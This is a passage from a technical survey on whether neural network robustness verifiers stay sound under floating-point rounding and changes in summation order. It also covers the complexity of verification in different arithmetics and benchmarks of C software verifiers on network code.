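On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly verifies more inputs than the Lipschitz check in real arithmetic but far fewer in float32. Murray explains that the Lipschitz method adds one error term to each margin, and this term grows from layer to layer with the spectral norms. GPUPoly's widening applies to every product, and its effects accumulate across each layer's width and the network's depth. Neither tool lost any certificates when rounding was accounted for in double-precision execution.

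GPUPoly was also slower, at 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a data-centre GPU. But the comparison favours the Lipschitz method, because the networks were trained in a way that keeps their Lipschitz constants small. The results do not show how the two tools would compare on ordinarily trained networks, whose global Lipschitz constants are often too large to certify anything.

### Small margins and unsupported kernels

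The transfer argument is inconclusive for an input whose margin is smaller than the deviation bound. The result is then "unknown", since the float32 network may still be robust there. The bound can be large even when the true deviation is zero, because it allows for rounding error in every sum, including those that incur none.

In half precision, Murray's check certified no test input, and neither did the modified GPUPoly. With $u = 2^{-11}$ and $n = 784$ products, $(1+u)^n - 1$ is about 0.47, so the error bound for one dot product is nearly half the sum of the products' absolute values. For CIFAR-10's first layer, $nu$ is 1.5, and Murray's certifier does not analyse layers with a value that large. These results assume that the additions also take place in half precision. Accelerators often multiply half-precision numbers and accumulate the products in float32, which rounds much less, but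 Murray leaves that case to future work.

The second premise fails for kernels outside the error model. Tensor cores that cut off bits before adding can produce larger errors than rounding to nearest allows, and Winograd and FFT convolutions round intermediate values that the formula for $D_\ell$ does not include. Conversion to TF32 alone would exceed the bound for many inputs, because rounding both the weight and the input to 11 significant bits can change their product by about one part in a thousand, which is about twenty times $\gamma_{784}$.

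The three premises are not specific to float32, so the same argument would work for a tensor core or a TF32 kernel that has its own error bound.

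## When only the order of operations changes

A verifier without an error bound for the deployed kernel can certify a property that the kernel violates. Jia and Rinard were the first to exploit this systematically. They treated the five PyTorch convolution routines as five definitions of one network and searched for inputs that contradicted MIPVerify's certificates.

### Five definitions of one network

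Jia and Rinard trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The perturbation radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They drew 32 MIPVerify-certified images from each test set.

The margins around an ordinary certified image are usually far larger than any rounding error, so Jia and Rinard darkened each image until MIPVerify only just accepted it. They then used the verifier to find the point in the surrounding ball with the smallest margin. Starting at that point, they made random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel value, for up to 1,000 rounds, and kept those that lowered the margin computed by the kernel. The search succeeded if the kernel assigned a different class to an image inside the ball.

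Jia and Rinard prove that such borderline images exist for practically every classifier. If the network is continuous, the smallest real-valued margin in a ball changes continuously as the ball's centre moves. This minimum is positive at an input that the network classifies robustly and negative at an input from another class, so it takes every small positive value somewhere between them. A complete verifier for the real-valued network therefore has to certify some inputs whose margins are smaller than the kernel's rounding error, however small that error is.

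The table shows how many of the 32 certificates the search refuted for each routine. (cuDNN is NVIDIA's library of neural network routines.)

| Convolution routine | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN Winograd | 7 | 25 |

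The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution accounts for 32 of these successes, which fits its larger rounding errors. The other 238 cases are weak evidence that the certificates hold, because MIPVerify often ran out of time and left the search with a starting point whose margin was too large. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the kernel's margin at the starting point was below $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$, and in 18 of these the kernel misclassified the starting point itself.

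Summation order is only one of several possible causes. The Winograd routine multiplies different numbers from the other four. MIPVerify's solver also makes its own rounding errors, so some of the certificates may have been false even for the real-valued network. But Jia and Rinard's main conclusion does not depend on the cause. The robustness formula does not define the network's output at the level of bits, so it is unclear which routine a certificate covers. Jia and Rinard asked developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. They also warned against informal safety allowances, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, because no one had proved that any such allowance was large enough.

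CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds a network's outputs with linear functions, was harder to refute. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are overestimates and so require a larger margin. Jia and Rinard did refute it on all five routines, but only with a network whose weights they had chosen for the purpose.

Later researchers have defined their targets more carefully. PyRAT's developers chose real arithmetic, and Murray chose float32 execution under the standard error model. Manino and colleagues verify the network as a C program, whose source code shows the order of the additions. They point out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks, leaves out the implementation details that such a proof needs. Szász and colleagues asked what happens to a verifier's bounds when only the order of operations changes.

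### Interval analysis follows one order

Their answer for interval analysis consists of three propositions. If $\nabla$ and $\Delta$ denote rounding down and up to a float32 number, interval analysis computes the sum of two intervals as

$$[a^-, a^+] + [b^-, b^+] = [\nabla(a^- + b^-),\ \Delta(a^+ + b^+)].$$

To bound a longer sum, the verifier has to add the intervals in some order.

Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the real-valued result, a property called theoretical soundness. It holds because each rounding moves the endpoints outwards. The verifier can add the terms in any order, since the exact sum is the same in every order.

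They also prove that the interval contains the floating-point result if the deployed network adds in the same order as the verifier. The reason is that rounding preserves order. If $a$ and $b$ lie in their intervals, then

$$\nabla(a^- + b^-) \le \mathrm{fl}(a^- + b^-) \le \mathrm{fl}(a + b) \le \mathrm{fl}(a^+ + b^+) \le \Delta(a^+ + b^+),$$

and the same argument applies at every later addition. An interval analysis in one order is therefore sound for the fixed-order float32 network with that order.

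Their third result is negative, because the interval can miss the floating-point result of computing in a different order. An example in float32 is the sum $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$, whose exact value is 2.

| Order | Interval | Float32 result |
|---|---|---|
| $((1 + 1) + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ | $[2, 2]$ | 2 |
| $((2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}) + 1$ | $[1, 3]$ | 1 |
| $((2^{24} + 1) + 1) - 2^{24}$ | $[0, 4]$ | 0 |

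In the order as written, the partial sums are $2$, $2^{24} + 2$ and $2$. All are float32 numbers, so nothing needs rounding and the interval is a single point. If the program instead adds each 1 to $2^{24}$ separately, each addition is a tie that rounds back to $2^{24}$, and the result is 0. A verifier that uses the written order would prove that the output is at least 1.5, but a machine that uses the other order would violate that bound.

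The interval $[2, 2]$ is the best possible answer for the real-valued network, so a more precise verifier would not help. A wider number format does not help either. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), a set of slides for a research project, shows the same effect in double precision for the terms $2^{53}$, 1 and 1. Adding the ones first gives an interval containing only $2^{53} + 2$, but the other orders return $2^{53}$.

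The verifier's number format matters as well as its order of operations. The chain of inequalities above still works if the verifier uses float32 and the deployed network uses double precision, because every float32 endpoint is also a double-precision number. It can fail if the formats are swapped. For the three-term neuron, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, left-to-right analysis in double precision gives $[1, 1]$, while a float32 program that adds in the same order returns 0. To cover the deployed network, interval analysis has to use the same order of operations as the network and a format no more precise than the network's.

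### Polyhedra and zonotopes

Plain intervals are often too wide because they ignore dependencies between units, such as two units responding to the same pixel. Zonotopes and polyhedral methods such as DeepPoly track these dependencies. A zonotope writes each unit's value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Both kinds of method still add up their coefficients and constants in some order. In $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ no input varies, so all the coefficients are zero and only the constants remain. If the method does nothing beyond rounding outwards, it again gets $[2, 2]$. Szász and colleagues treat zonotopes in two further propositions.

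ERAN's extra error term does not always cover the results of other orders. It probably does for this sum, because an error term proportional to $2^{24}$ amounts to a few units and the results of different orders are at most 2 apart. But with a thousand ones instead of two, a verifier that adds the ones first gets 1,000 plus or minus a few units, while a program that adds each one to $2^{24}$ separately loses them all and returns 0.

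### Why sorting does not find the extreme order

The smallest and largest results over all orders of addition would give the tightest possible bounds for the any-order float32 network. Four terms can be added in only 15 distinct ways, but a real layer has far too many orders to try. A verifier would therefore need a rule for choosing the orders that give these two results, and sorting the terms is the obvious candidate.

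Adding the terms $1$, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ from largest to smallest gives $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0$, the lowest result that any order can give. If the 1 is replaced with a 3, the same rule gives 4, the highest possible result, because $2^{24} + 3$ is a tie that rounds up to $2^{24} + 4$. The direction of the error depends on the last bits of the numbers, which sorting by size does not take into account.

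With both small terms present, sorting finds neither extreme. The exact sum of $1$, $3$, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ is 4.

| Order | Float32 result |
|---|---|
| increasing | 4 |
| decreasing | 4 |
| increasing absolute value | 4 |
| decreasing absolute value | 4 |
| $((2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}) + 3$ | 3 |
| $((2^{24} + 3) - 2^{24}) + 1$ | 5 |

Of the 15 orders, 11 return 4, two return 3 and two return 5. To return 5, the program has to add the 3 to $2^{24}$, which rounds up by 1, and add the 1 either last or directly to $-2^{24}$, where the sum is exact. If it adds the 1 to $2^{24} + 4$ instead, the sum is another tie, which rounds down and cancels the gain. Each addition thus affects how later ones round, so the best choice at one step depends on the steps that follow.

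The problem is even harder in a network because the terms change with the input, so the order that produces the most extreme result at one point of the ball may not do so at another. Different units can also use different orders, and an error that raises one unit's output may raise or lower the margin, depending on later weights.

Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme result is NP-hard, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. They cite Kao and Wang, who proved that it is NP-hard to find the order of addition with the smallest worst-case error when a sum has both positive and negative terms. This proof does not settle the conjecture, because a verifier must find the most harmful order rather than the most accurate one.

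### Tests on deployed networks and verifiers

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues built networks that react to their deployment environment. They ran them in eight environments that differed in software library, processor and batch size. With identical weights, accuracy was 98.11 per cent in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. Accumulated rounding noise cannot explain an accuracy so far below guessing, which arose because the networks were designed to misclassify in those environments.

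They then ran ten verifier configurations, including versions of α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, on the networks. Three tests concerned the order of operations and one concerned precision. A practically sound verifier would not certify an input that some permitted execution misclassified.

| Test | Configurations that passed (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Order, easiest | 10 |
| Order, intermediate | 4 |
| Order, hardest | 0 |
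| Precision | 0 |

Passing one order test is weak evidence of practical soundness. The propositions on interval analysis suggest that a verifier can pass by luck if its own summation order matches the harmful one or if its bounds are loose enough to include the bad result. All ten configurations passed the easiest test, but each failed at least two of the others.

### Artificial networks and ordinary ones

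Szász and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are easy to recognise on inspection, and they describe their motivation as theoretical. For that purpose, it matters little whether anyone would deploy such a network, because a single false certificate is enough to show that a verifier is not practically sound. Evidence from ordinary networks is more relevant to developers who trained their own network and want to know how far to trust its certificate.

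Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied the unpredictable order of atomic additions. PyTorch Geometric, an extension of PyTorch for graph data, uses these additions by default when a node sums information from its neighbours. Reordering the sums changed some predictions without any change to the input.

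Their main example is a ten-layer graph network that sorts scientific papers by topic, using the citations between them. They trained 100 copies and tested each on 500 papers. The table gives the average number of correct predictions. In the column for repeated runs, a prediction counts as wrong if any of 10,000 runs misclassifies the paper. For the next column, the GPU also ran matrix multiplications of a size the researchers had tuned to cause errors. The last column uses the most harmful order that an optimisation method could find.

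| Change to the input | Deterministic kernels | 10,000 repeated runs | Competing GPU load | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Random noise, strength 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| Targeted attack, strength 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

Without any attack on the input, the worst order found reduces the number of correct predictions by 3 out of 500. The effect is larger with a perturbed input, probably because the perturbation moves more inputs close to the decision boundary. Shanmugavelu and colleagues report that the largest drop in accuracy under a competing load is 4.6 per cent, for the targeted attack in the last row. The averages in that row show a smaller drop of 13 predictions, which is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1 per cent of the original 316. The counts vary between the 100 trained copies, with standard deviations of 8 to 21 predictions,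 so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

For ordinary networks, reordering operations matters near the decision boundary but rarely elsewhere. Jia and Rinard, and later Murray, also found their counterexamples for these networks at inputs that barely qualified for a certificate.

### Fixing the order

If summation order causes the problem, a developer could commit to one order and verify the network for it. The positive result on interval analysis supports this. A verifier that adds in the deployed order, in the same format or a less precise one, gives bounds that hold for the deployed network. This may well be the best solution for a small controller that runs as a single C program with known compiler settings.

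Verifying a network for one order of operations is harder when the network runs on a machine learning library, because the developer has to know the order in every kernel, which libraries rarely document, and the order has to stay the same after verification. Deterministic kernels do not guarantee that it will. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis of servers for large language models, which concludes that a typical run of such a model involves no atomic additions. Each kernel is deterministic for a given batch, but users still get different answers to the same request, mainly because the number of requests that the server processes together changes with other people's requests.

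Enforcing one order also takes work. Shanmugavelu and colleagues replaced the default aggregation in PyTorch Geometric with a deterministic operation for their control experiment, but they do not offer this as a general solution. They expect it to require substantial rewriting and are unsure whether the result could keep both the original functions and adequate speed. Yao and colleagues likewise say that existing systems that eliminate such variation reduce performance and require considerable engineering effort, so TAO accepts any result within a tolerance.

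The precision test also shows that a fixed order of operations is not enough. The developer has to fix the whole computation, including the formats and any fused operations.

### Orders that machines use

The any-order float32 network includes many orders that no real kernel would use, so a verifier that covers them all may reject a network that is safe on every existing machine. The tests by Szász and colleagues give this objection some support, because none of the eight environments used the order that triggers the network in the hardest test. They define practical soundness only over outputs that the environment can produce. The failures on the hardest test therefore show that the ten configurations are unsound for an environment that permits every order, but do not show that they are unsound for those eight. The swings in accuracy, however, occurred in real environments.

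Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared how much reordering can change a single sum with how much it does in practice. They used a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, in double precision on an NVIDIA H100, and chose an input exactly on the decision boundary, where the sum should be zero. The computed sum varied by about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ in either direction across the rearrangements they tried, and by about $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ across 1,000 identical runs of the real parallel sum. As they moved the input away from the boundary in steps of $10^{-12}$, the predicted class stopped changing after 700 steps in the real runs and after 2,400 steps for the rearrangements.

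For inputs of ordinary size, around 1, the any-order error bound for this sum in double precision is about $10^{-13}$, so variations of $10^{-9}$ are possible only if the inputs were tens of thousands of times larger. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that beyond 2,400 steps no order can change the class. They chose the weights so that only 1,000 rearrangements would need testing, but the 1,000 products still differ from one another, so these rearrangements do not cover every order. The 2,400-step limit is therefore observed rather than proven. Comparing the rearrangements with the real runs is more informative than either number alone, and it suggests that repeated runs show only part of the possible variation.

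The researchers also recorded the order in which parts of a large sum finished on another NVIDIA chip, the GH200. They compared pairs of runs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For repeated runs of the same sum, the values ranged from 0.31 to 0.70. The order changed from run to run but was far from random, so most possible orders were presumably very unlikely.

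Verifying only the orders seen in testing is still unsafe. Running other programs on the same GPU changed the distribution of orders, as did dividing the GPU into virtual parts, which cloud providers do. In the experiment with the linear classifier, a suitable competing load pushed inputs near the boundary into a chosen class at least 82.7 per cent of the time. Misclassifications that appear once in a thousand runs on an idle machine can become common on a busy one. A proof about a shared GPU should therefore cover every order that the kernel's design permits, which is usually fewer than all orders but more than appear in testing.

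### Verifiers that cover every order

A sound verifier doesn't have to find the extreme order. It only needs an interval that contains the results of all orders, and the standard any-order error bound supplies one. For $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$, each term passes through at most three additions and the absolute values add up to $2^{25} + 2$, so every order returns a value within about 6 of the exact sum:

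$$|\hat s - 2| \ \le\ \gamma_3\,(2^{25} + 2) \ \approx\ 6.$$

The resulting interval is about $[-4, 8]$, but the 15 possible orders return only 0, 1 and 2. The bound is safe and easy to compute, but six times as wide as necessary. If the NP-hardness conjecture is correct, no efficient method can always find the exact range, but a verifier could still be sound for every order and sometimes answer "unknown".

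Murray's float32 check, which allows the products to be summed in any order, is a verifier of this kind. *Spec2Weights* (2026) instead designs the network so that no partial sum needs rounding, and its certificates therefore hold for any summation order.

The optimisation method of Shanmugavelu and colleagues searches for an order of terms that changes a network's prediction. It represents the order as a matrix and adjusts that matrix step by step to increase the classification error. Finding such an order disproves a claim that the prediction holds under every order, but a failed search does not prove the claim, because the search is heuristic and rearranges the terms without trying every way to bracket them. The researchers call the results worst-case bounds and recommend adding the method to robustness verification tools.

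In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers that aim to prove such claims, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, both based on a new algorithm for handling non-associative addition. Their names suggest that the first uses interval bound propagation and the second uses a symbolic method that tracks connections between units. According to the announcement, they are the only verifiers that can bound the numerical errors that the altered networks rely on. Szász and colleagues were still preparing a paper then, and Murray's check appeared a month later, so this claim may already be out of date.

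Such a verifier should also certify ordinary networks as well as reject altered ones. A very loose bound is enough to reject altered networks. Murray's check, for example, certified nothing on them at the standard radii. FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic would be an advance if their intervals were closer to the range from 0 to 2 than to the range from −4 to 8, because they could then certify more inputs of ordinary networks for every order of operations.

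## How hard the question is in each arithmetic

The work a complete verifier must do depends on the arithmetic. Theorists usually study its task as the *reachability problem*, which is to decide whether a given network has an input that meets one given condition and produces an output that meets another. If the output condition describes a violation, such as class $j$ scoring at least as high as the predicted class $c$, then "yes" means that a counterexample exists. Checking robustness involves one such problem for each competing class.

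A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, meaning one that a program can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. For robustness, the short proof shows that the property fails, so a robust network may have no short proof that it is robust.

### ReLU networks over the rationals

Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete when the weights are rational, the arithmetic is exact, and the input and output conditions are lists of linear inequalities. They argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that this argument doesn't limit the length of the guessed numbers, and an input with exponentially many digits would be too long to check in polynomial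 time.

Their repaired argument guesses something else:

1. For each hidden unit, guess whether it passes its value on or outputs zero.
2. Replace each ReLU by the identity or by zero, according to the guess. The network is now a single affine map.
3. Write one linear program that contains the input condition, the output condition and, for each unit, an inequality that forces its sum to have the guessed sign.
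4. Solve the linear program, which takes polynomial time.

The short proof is the activation pattern, with one bit per unit. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length, so a short input exists and the original claim was correct. The difficulty comes from the number of possible activation patterns. A network with ten hidden units needs at most 1,024 linear programs, one for each pattern, however many inputs it has.

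The verification problem is NP-hard because networks can encode logical formulas. The standard problem 3SAT is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". With 0 for false and 1 for true, $1 - x$ computes "not" and $1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ computes "or". The inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the encoding must also force them to be 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues found that Katz and colleagues' condition for this holds for every number in the interval, and replaced it with $x - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 1) = 0$, which holds only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange show that verification stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

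### What rounding does to the linear program

The second step of the argument fails in float32. Fixing the state of every ReLU doesn't remove the roundings, and each rounding turns a linear function into a step function. For example, the float32 sum $1 \oplus x$ takes 8,388,609 different values as $x$ runs from 0 to 1. A first-layer unit with 784 inputs has one ReLU but 1,568 roundings, one for each product and one for each addition. The proof could include a guess for the result of every rounding, but those guesses would already contain the whole computation, leaving nothing for the linear program to solve.

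In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) describe the same obstacle for quantised networks, which compute with short fixed-point numbers. The activation function becomes a staircase with exponentially many flat pieces, which makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient.

Networks without activation functions show the difference most clearly. Over the rationals, a single linear program decides reachability for them. In float32, the step from 0 to 1 that such networks can produce by rounding also gives them a logical "or". For $a$ and $b$ equal to 0 or 1, let

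$$t = 1.25 \times 2^{-24}\,(a + b), \qquad \mathrm{or}(a, b) = 2^{23}\big((1 \oplus t) \oplus (-1)\big).$$

If both are 0, then $t = 0$ and the result is 0. If one or both are 1, then $t$ is $1.25 \times 2^{-24}$ or $2.5 \times 2^{-24}$, so $1 + t$ rounds to $1 + 2^{-23}$ and the result is 1. Replacing $a + b$ with a single input turns every float32 number in $[0, 1]$ into 0 or 1, so the encoding needs no extra condition to restrict inputs to those two values. This "or" operation and $1 - x$ for "not" are enough to build any 3SAT formula, with a network whose size is proportional to the formula's. If the steps go into separate layers, each unit adds only two numbers, so the summation order does not affect the result. Reachability is therefore NP-hard for float32 networks even without activation functions.

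However, the argument that failed for rational networks works when numbers are rounded to a fixed format. A float32 input has 32 bits per entry, so it is always a short proof, and running the network checks it. This holds for the fixed-order network and for any kernel with a bit-exact model that runs in polynomial time. For the any-order network, the proof must also list a harmful order for every unit, because finding that order may be NP-hard, as Szász and colleagues conjecture.

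### Formats of any width

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, work out the complexity of verification for fixed-point and floating-point formats of every width. One of the two things they vary is the language of the conditions, which can be linear inequalities or *bit-vector* formulas. Bit-vector formulas treat numbers as strings of bits and combine them with bitwise "and", "or", "not" and equality. They can require, for example, that two outputs end in the same bit.

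The difficulty also depends on whether the weights are already in the format. If they are not, the input consists of a network with rational weights and a separate number that gives the format's width. That number is written in binary, so 31 digits are enough to specify a format with a billion bits.

| Problem | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational network, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not studied |
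| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width given separately, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, floating point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, any floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger, although nobody has proved this. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long.

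The results in the second row rest on guessing an input and running the network. This works for any condition, linear or not, that a program can check in polynomial time. The problems remain NP-hard because the 3SAT encoding needs only 1/2 and some small whole numbers, which every reasonable format can represent.

The PSPACE bound needs a different method, because a billion-bit input is too long to store. Alsmann and colleagues read all inputs and outputs in parallel, one bit position at a time, starting from the least significant. As in addition by hand, the procedure stores a carry for each unit. It also guesses the activation pattern and how each result rounds, stores these guesses, and checks them later. They bound the carry by the number of inputs times the largest weight, whatever the width, so the memory stays polynomial. The procedure also avoids storing the long expansions of the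 weights by computing their digits directly. For example, it can find the billionth binary digit of 1/3 using remainders of powers of two.

Floating-point addition complicates this scheme because it first aligns the two numbers. If their exponents differ by $\delta$, each bit of one number meets a bit of the other that lies $\delta$ positions away, and the procedure has to store the $\delta$ bits in between. With an $e$-bit exponent, $\delta$ can be almost $2^e$, so the memory needed can be exponential in $e$ if $e$ is part of the input, but is bounded by a constant if $e$ is fixed. With the 8 exponent bits of float32, for example, the exponents of two normal numbers differ by at most 253, however long the significand is.

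Alsmann and colleagues consider a fixed exponent width realistic, since formats such as float32 and bfloat16 share one. Without this restriction, their algorithm guesses the whole exponentially long input, which gives the NEXPTIME bound. It is not known whether the general problem is harder than PSPACE.

### Where the extra hardness comes from

Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness result. Checking whether a bit-vector formula of the kind they use has a solution is only NP-complete, so they concluded that "the additional hardness really comes from the quantized neural networks". Others have read the result as showing that quantising a network makes it harder to verify. Manino and colleagues, for instance, cite it as an indication that real-valued verifiers may be solving a fundamentally easier problem. Alsmann and colleagues disagree and attribute the increase in complexity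 to the richer specification language.

The proof by Henzinger and colleagues encodes logical formulas that contain "for all" and "there exists". For example, one such formula states that for every truth value $a$ there is a different truth value $b$. The encoding represents each variable as a string of two bits, one for the case $a = 0$ and one for $a = 1$. One part of the network always outputs 01, the values of $a$ in the two cases. Another part can output any two bits, which represent the choice of $b$ in each case. The output condition requires the two strings to differ at every position. The string 10 for $b$ satisfies it, so the statement is true. With 30 variables under "for all", the strings need $2^{30}$ bits, and a single bitwise formula checks about a billion cases.

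The theorems of Alsmann and colleagues support only part of their correction. They show that quantising a network to a given format leaves the problem NP-complete. But the second row of the table shows that bit-vector conditions also leave it NP-complete when the weights are already in the format. The jump to PSPACE requires both bit-vector conditions and a width that can be exponentially large. Alsmann and colleagues also mention that bit-vector formulas can describe non-convex sets, but this is not enough to explain the jump. Conditions that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" can describe non-convex sets too, and *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that over the reals they reduce to ordinary reachability.

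The evidence that a large width is harmless with linear conditions is weaker. The proof is brief and assumes that converting the weights to the format takes polynomial time, but writing out 1/3 to a billion bits takes at least a billion steps. It also bounds the length of the counterexample with a theorem about linear programs that applies to the exact network, not the rounded one. The result may still be true, but it is safer to rely on it only for widths comparable to the size of the network's description.

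None of this affects a float32 network, whose numbers are always 32 bits wide. Its reachability problem is NP-complete for both kinds of condition. Henzinger and colleagues note that their specification language is more expressive than the usual properties require.

### Smooth activation functions

The contrast between the two arithmetics is much greater for networks that use sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLU. Over the reals, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide reachability for these networks, even with unlimited time.

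The sigmoid is $e^x/(e^x + 1)$, so a question about a sigmoid network is a question about real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such question that does not involve the exponential. Whether an algorithm can also decide those that do is known as Tarski's problem, and it has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. NLReLU, the function $\ln(1 + \max(0, x))$, matters because logarithms turn products into sums, which a layer can compute.

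A small tolerance removes the obstacle. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether the network's output can reach $-\varepsilon$, instead of 0, is NP-complete for activation functions with a Lipschitz constant, including ReLU and sigmoid. The tolerance should do little harm to the transfer argument, which already needs margins larger than the rounding error.

For a fixed float32 program, every property of this kind is decidable, whatever the activation function. The program has finitely many possible inputs, and an algorithm can run it on all of them. Tarski's problem does not arise, because each call to the exponential function returns a particular float32 number.

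This is a weak guarantee because a float32 variable has $2^{32}$ bit patterns, about 4.3 billion. At a billion runs per second, testing a function on every input takes about four seconds for one variable and 585 years for two. There are about $10^{7552}$ possible float32 images with 784 pixels. Restricting every pixel to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 still leaves about 5 million values per pixel and more than $10^{5250}$ images.

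Exhaustive testing is therefore realistic only for networks with very few input variables, but it works well for them. Manino and colleagues trained 16 small networks to approximate a polynomial of one variable and found each network's exact largest error by running it on every float32 number between $-2$ and $3$, about 2.15 billion values.

### Software verifiers on network code

To check a property over many inputs, a bit-precise verifier has to reason about them together. Software verifiers do this for ordinary C programs. A typical one translates the program and the property into a logical formula, which a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that violate the property. Many solvers turn each arithmetic operation into a circuit of logic gates, so the search runs over individual bits.

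Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well this works for neural networks. It contains 912 C programs, of which 450 satisfy their property ("safe") and 462 violate it ("unsafe"). Some programs implement a single mathematical function, some a layer with 2 to 10 inputs, and some a network with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program declares its inputs as arbitrary float32 values, restricts them to the required region and calls an error function if the output is wrong. The verifier must determine whether the program can ever make that call.

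Manino and colleagues took the correct answers from exhaustive testing, from the way they constructed the network, or from counterexamples that they reran in C. For 125 safe programs converted from VNN-Comp, they instead had to trust verifiers that reason about the real-valued network.

The tests covered eight verifiers in the versions entered in the 2024 software verification competition, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

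| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |

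On average, 11 per cent of the verdicts were correct, 3 per cent were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but do not certify a faulty program. Only PeSCo declared unsafe programs safe, and all ten cases were networks that encode logical formulas. Some of the correct verdicts may be luck, since random guessing would be right about half the time.

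The verifiers' performance fell quickly with network size. The average verifier solved 42 per cent of the programs with a single layer, but between 6 and 10 per cent of those with small artificial networks. On the 331 programs converted from VNN-Comp, whose networks have 64 to 512 neurons, CBMC gave 80 correct answers and the other seven verifiers gave none. Real-valued verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, including robustness.

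Even ESBMC, which gave the most correct verdicts of the tools that gave no wrong ones, reached its limit on small problems. Among the networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, it proved properties safe only for the smallest, which have 69 to 77 parameters. Among the networks that encode logical formulas, it solved all those with 5 variables, where there are only 32 possible assignments, and four with 8 variables. It solved 6 of the 96 programs with one-variable polynomial networks, although exhaustive testing had settled all 96.

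Verification can be NP-complete in both arithmetics despite this gap, because NP-completeness describes the worst case and does not depend on polynomial factors. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verification of quantised networks is feasible without asymptotic overhead. In practice, a real-valued verifier searches over the states of the ReLUs and solves the rest by linear programming. A bit-precise verifier must also account for every rounding, and the 784-input example has over a thousand roundings per ReLU.

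Progress has also been uneven. Manino and colleagues ran the competition versions of ESBMC from 2018 to 2026 on the same programs. The 2022 version gave 421 correct and 315 wrong answers because a faulty algorithm made it declare far too many programs safe. Nobody noticed the fault until the first edition of the benchmark appeared in 2023. The 2024 version gave 162 correct answers and made no errors. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers but wrongly declared ten programs safe. The 2026 version again made no errors but gave only 114 correct answers.

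### The C mathematics library

Many of the false alarms came from functions such as the exponential and tanh, which C programs take from the standard library `math.h`. To analyze a call to `tanhf`, a verifier needs a specification of what the function returns, but the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation.

The C standard leaves the accuracy of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to the implementation, as it does for the functions in `math.h`. Manino and colleagues found that it specifies rounding only for the fused multiply-add. A proof about a C program therefore has to assume that the compiler and the processor follow IEEE 754. C23, the newest version of the standard, is meant to bring `math.h` into line with IEEE 754.

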